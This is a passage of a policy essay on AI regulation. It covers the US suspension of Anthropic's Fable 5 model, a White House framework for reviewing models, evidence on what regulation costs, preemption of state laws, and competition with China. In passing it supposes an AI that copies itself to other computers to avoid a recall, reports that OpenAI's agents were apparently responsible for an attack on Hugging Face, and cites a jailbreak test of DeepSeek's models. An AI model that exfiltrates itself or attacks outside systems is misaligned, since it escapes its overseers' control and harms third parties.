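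Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two powers the letter cites. The first, a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, fits poorly because the order covered foreign nationals from every country and didn't identify any military-intelligence use. The second is a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

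Even if the government could control the models, it may not have been able to treat their use as an export. Revealing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can legally count as exporting it. But a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, which are the numbers needed to run a copy.

The government could reply that a rival can use a model's answers to train its own model (distillation). According to the Harvard essay, this reply is unconvincing because export rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as revealing its source code, even though an expert might be able to reconstruct the code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government's case is at least plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack.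 This argument is a stronger case for blocking dangerous answers than for blocking all foreign users. He notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law didn't clearly cover it.

On June 23, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order. The suspension shows that the government could make Anthropic withdraw a model, but not that a court would have upheld the order.

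### Two lessons from the suspension

Shapira welcomed the suspension in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, even though he thought the government had bad motives and handled it badly. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence and argued that the order proved governments can pause AI. The order is good evidence that a government can quickly stop a company from selling a model. The free-market R Street Institute argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, but Anthropic's servers acted as one.

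Stopping dangerous development would be harder. The order didn't prevent Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training more powerful ones. Anthropic complied within hours, but an AI that had copied itself to other computers wouldn't comply, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded its weights.

The suspension also supports the fear that officials will use such powers arbitrarily. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

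The government's order to Anthropic may reflect a worry about powerful models in general rather than a personal vendetta. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI agreed to a similar government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, although that was a request and not an order.

Both lessons can be correct, because officials can use the same power to stop a dangerous model or to punish a company they dislike. But zero regulation would not have protected Anthropic, since the government acted without an AI law. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

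### The White House evaluation framework

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had ordered officials to design a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are powerful enough to qualify. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorize a compulsory licensing system.

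Officials completed the framework in August but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

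The framework also excludes open-weight models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) notes that this omits the Chinese models that most worry Washington, including those from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some smaller American developers expect to benefit from the exclusion, while others fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed.

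Participation may not be entirely voluntary. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. After what happened to Fable 5, a company might submit its next model even though no law requires it.

The government may also lack the staff for careful reviews. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department's testing center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. The history of drug approval suggests that an understaffed reviewer causes needless delay. An understaffed AI reviewer could also miss dangers without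 anyone finding out, because the process is voluntary and the results are secret.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make reviews mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

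That deadline limits the harm from a slow regulator. Suppose the reviews delayed advanced AI by 60 days in total and caused no other harm. By the break-even test, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should support the reviews if they would remove more than about 1.2% of that risk. But the reviews would examine models for usefulness in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would also take place only before release, which would be too late to prevent an incident during development like the attack on Hugging Face.

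## What regulation costs, and the rivalry with China

A law that makes AI slightly safer could still do more harm than good if it drove out small companies or let a less careful country take the lead. Opponents of AI regulation often predict both.

### Europe's privacy law

Some of the best evidence on how digital regulation affects innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the European Union in May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

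The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investment in the EU and the United States before and after that date. In a 2018 working paper, they estimated that the law reduced the number of weekly deals in the EU by 17.6% and the money raised in an average deal by 39.6%. The data covered only the law's first few months. The comparison also exaggerates Europe's loss if investors moved their money to American companies, because moving $10 million from Europe to the United States widens the gap between them by $20 million.

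In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR, the EU's privacy law, led about a third of the apps to leave the store and that launches of new apps fell by half. They estimate that in the long run the law reduces the benefit people get from apps by about a third. But almost any app could have European users, so they had no good group of unaffected apps to compare against. Some of the apps that left may also have misused people's data, which the law was meant to stop. And a developer who withdraws an app hasn't necessarily gone out of business.

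Small companies seem to have suffered most. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated in 2022 that profits fell by about 8% at companies exposed to the law, and by almost twice as much at small technology companies. They found no significant effect on the largest technology companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied which outside suppliers 27,000 websites used for technology such as advertising and analytics tools. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers. They tended to keep Google and Facebook, so the market had become 17% more concentrated. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

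These results support the worry that regulation helps large companies. But GDPR applies to almost every business with European customers and restricts the data those businesses need, so it is a better guide to broad AI laws, such as Colorado's original law on algorithmic discrimination, than to a law like SB 53 that covers a few frontier developers.

### Estimates for AI laws

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. It also estimated that a small business that used a high-risk system might have to spend up to €400,000. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which receives money from large technology companies.

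The center took its basic figures from a study that the European Commission had paid for. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study, replied that the center had misread it. The study found that compliance could add about 17% to the cost of an AI system. This applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of the total, and only to companies that weren't already doing anything the law required. The Commission had an interest in a low estimate because it was proposing the law, but the CEPS objection is about how the center used the figures, which anyone can check.

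Neither estimate is much of a guide to the cost of regulating frontier models, because the 2021 proposal had no special rules for them. In November 2025 the Commission estimated that simplifying its rules on data, cybersecurity and AI would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Only part of that saving would come from changes to the AI Act. The Commission was promoting the simplification, so this time it had an interest in a high estimate.

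### Large developers, small companies and open models

The FRONTIER Act shows how much the burden of a law depends on its thresholds. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the heaviest duties apply only to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Suppose such a developer hired 100 specialists to comply with the act, at $500,000 a year each. They would cost $50 million a year, or at most 1.5% of its development spending. If a broad state law required a start-up with a $3 million budget to hire just one of these specialists, that hire would use up 17% of the budget.

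The extra cost to large developers is probably lower still, because the state laws so far mostly require what the industry was already doing, as CSIS also finds. Charlie Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI satisfies California's law with a "barebones" safety framework written in general terms. This suggests that developers can comply cheaply without doing much for safety.

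Delay costs a frontier developer much more than paperwork. If a new model would bring in $12 billion a year, a one-month wait for a license postpones $1 billion of revenue, which is 20 times the annual cost of the 100 specialists. Cost is therefore a much better argument against licensing than against reporting.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the FRONTIER Act places no duties on companies that don't develop frontier models. But he thinks the act's thresholds would let a new company spend far more than $10 billion on research and escape the strictest checks because it had no revenue yet. He would apply those checks to any developer that passed either threshold.

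Developers of open models can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded, and they can't withdraw it, so they may be unable to meet a duty to monitor use or shut a model down. But they can publish test results as easily as any other developer. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those in any later "substantial modification". A small company that modifies a very large open model might therefore have to publish a report. The commerce official in charge of the act would decide which modifications count.

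### Differing state laws

Many companies say they object less to any single rule than to 50 different ones. Matt Schruers told the December panel that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict collecting the information needed to do so. According to Keith, Schruers also warned that small businesses might withdraw from some states because they can't afford to comply. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute worries that a patchwork of laws could harm innovation and American competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

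The proposed solution is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Bullock explains that it would have replaced every AI-specific state law with "essentially nothing". ARI (2025) warned that the moratorium's broad wording threatened laws on consumer protection, children's online safety and government use of AI, as well as laws on developers. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. An attempt to attach preemption to a defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

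President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with "onerous" AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and by June the effort had stalled in the courts. In March 2026 the White House published a National AI Policy Framework, in which it asked Congress to preempt state laws that unduly burden innovation. The framework has no legal force, as the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions points out. Republican leaders planned to attach preemption to bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

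The two proposals that followed in 2026 would have created federal duties as well.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal duties for frontier developers | Length of preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Nearly all laws made specially for AI | None | 10 years |
| June 2026 draft | Laws on how developers build models | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Laws on catastrophic risk that cover transparency, audits and incident reports | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and emergency orders | Permanent |

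The moratorium would have brought the United States very close to zero regulation. General law would have remained, but the states would have lost their AI laws, and no federal law existed to replace them. Preemption under the FRONTIER Act would be different because frontier developers would still have federal duties. Bullock, who supports regulation, calls exchanging state duties for equivalent federal ones "a very reasonable compromise."

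He thought the June draft went further. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No earlier preemption law contains that phrase, so nobody could predict how courts would interpret it. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause. The sponsors then narrowed the clause, and according to King, Bullock called the resulting FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

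But the sponsors also dropped the time limit. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith reports that he was criticizing the current federal bill, but the three-year clause was in the June draft. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that preemption under the new bill would begin immediately and have no end date, while the federal system of outside checks would take years to set up. Meanwhile, a developer might face neither the audits that Illinois requires nor the federal ones. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was ready. Trahan's reported rewrite would go further and leave stricter state laws in place permanently.

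A company that objects only to differing state laws should be willing to accept a strong federal law. If it supports preempting state laws but opposes every federal duty, it is asking for zero regulation.

### The argument from China

Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, said that Americans should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. She wanted a national standard, but others use the same argument against AI laws in general. It has four steps:

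- AI rules slow American developers down.
- China doesn't slow its own developers down as much.
- Chinese developers therefore take the lead.
- A Chinese lead makes the outcome worse for safety or freedom.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that this reasoning fails even if national security is all that matters. He says it assumes that deregulation would make American AI advance much faster, give the United States a lasting lead, and make the country safer, and he rejects all three assumptions.

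On speed, Abiri relies partly on environmental law, citing a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. The finding is a useful warning against assuming that every rule is a serious burden. But a pause would stop an AI developer's main work, whereas a factory that must install a filter can keep operating.

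### How large the American lead is

Abiri reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety for a lead that disappears so quickly. The figures come from Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* and describe scores on a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. Two models can get similar scores there and still differ greatly in their ability to do research or find security flaws.

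Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated at the beginning of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In autumn 2026, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judged that the United States was still ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

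With a seven-month lead, American developers would still be almost six months ahead if a reporting duty delayed them by five weeks and China didn't slow down at all. On the same assumption, a one-year pause in the United States alone would put them five months behind. That may overstate the effect of a pause, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might advance more slowly without them, but a pause would still clearly endanger the American lead.

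A small gap also helps Abiri's case less than he thinks. It suggests that the leader gains little from rushing, since others soon catch up, but it also means a short delay could change who leads. Losing the lead for a while would do the most harm if the first country to build superintelligence gains a permanent advantage, and much less if rivals can copy each advance within a few months.

### Whether China slows its own developers

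China does regulate AI. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must make sure its output reflects "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

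So an American developer can release a chatbot with less government involvement than a Chinese developer can. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American developers anyway, which is evidence that a country can regulate AI releases without falling far behind.

The Chinese rules mostly govern what chatbots tell the public, though, and they exempt research that companies don't offer to the public. They probably do little to slow the training of more powerful models or to prevent a takeover by one. They also don't show that China would stop if the United States did. Max Tegmark expects China to avoid building something it can't control, but a government that wants to avoid that could still think its own developers can control AI.

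### Chips

Chinese developers also depend on advanced chips, and the United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022. These restrictions might do more to preserve the American lead than not having a reporting law.

American policy on chips has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. If the approved chips were all H200s running at 40% of their maximum speed, a tenth of them could carry out 10²⁶ calculations in about a month, enough to train a frontier model as the FRONTIER Act defines it.

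In November 2026 the Commerce Department also issued a rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centers abroad. Members of Congress want to go further and permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

Someone who opposes a five-week reporting delay because of China should worry far more about selling China hundreds of thousands of AI chips. But if she supports banning those sales, she no longer supports zero regulation in the strictest sense, because the ban would be a law specifically about AI hardware. She could still oppose any rule about how American companies develop AI.

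### The dialogue with China

The two governments also cooperate a little. China's commerce ministry says they held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced further talks on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their statements were almost the same, except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence" and China called it AI.

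Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is evidence that China's government takes some of the danger seriously, but neither government has agreed to slow down. McGuire thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage now. A week after Bessent's speech, there was still no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

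The channel gives the United States a reason to pass a reporting law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, a government might have nothing to pass on. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents were probably responsible. If similar agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might suspect a deliberate attack, and American officials could not correct them without information from the company. Under zero regulation, American officials would depend on the company to volunteer that information.

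### Why winning would help

Many people prefer an American lead because they fear that China's government would use powerful AI to control its own people and dominate other countries. This is a good reason to care who leads, provided the leader can control its AI. But someone whose main fear is misalignment has to explain why it matters who builds the AI, since a system that kills everyone would do so whichever country built it.

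She could reply that American developers are more careful. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center is part of a government competing with China, and the tests measured protection against misuse rather than misalignment. Still, the gap is large enough to be some evidence of how careful the developers were.

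An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that without a reporting law American developers would certainly keep their lead. Someone puts the risk of extinction at 20% if they lead and 25% if Chinese developers do. She thinks the law would remove a tenth of the risk from American developers and none of the risk from Chinese ones. If q is the chance that the law gives China the lead, she should support it if

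(1 − q) × 18% + q × 25% < 20%

which means that q must be below 29%. If she also thinks that Chinese domination would be 30% as bad as extinction, even with AI under control, the limit falls to 7%. The table adds the limits for someone who puts the risk at 80% under an American lead and 85% under a Chinese one.

| Risk if American developers lead | Limit on q if only extinction matters | Limit on q if Chinese domination also matters |
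|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 7% |
| 80% | 62% | 46% |

The argument from China therefore weakens as the estimate of misalignment risk rises, if the other assumptions stay the same. When the risk is higher, the law prevents more harm, and there is less chance of a future in which people control AI and China could use it to dominate others. A reporting duty is unlikely to exceed even the lowest limit, because a five-week delay would probably not lose a seven-month lead.

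But if a one-year American pause halved the risk from American developers and was certain to give China the lead, the person in the first row would face a 25% risk of extinction instead of 20%. She should therefore oppose the pause unless China joined it.

A lead can also reduce the danger from misalignment if the leader uses it to take extra precautions, the kind of pause that Bostrom most favors. A developer that is seven months ahead could run safety tests for six months and still finish first. This is probably the best reason for someone with a high p(doom) to want the United States to win. But if several American companies are only weeks apart, none of them can pause for that long on its own without risking being overtaken, so using the country's lead this way might take a law that made all of them stop for tests.

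Rules can also protect America's lead over China. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for securing their models' weights. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, they could erase a seven-month lead in a day, far more than American developers could lose by complying with a reporting duty.
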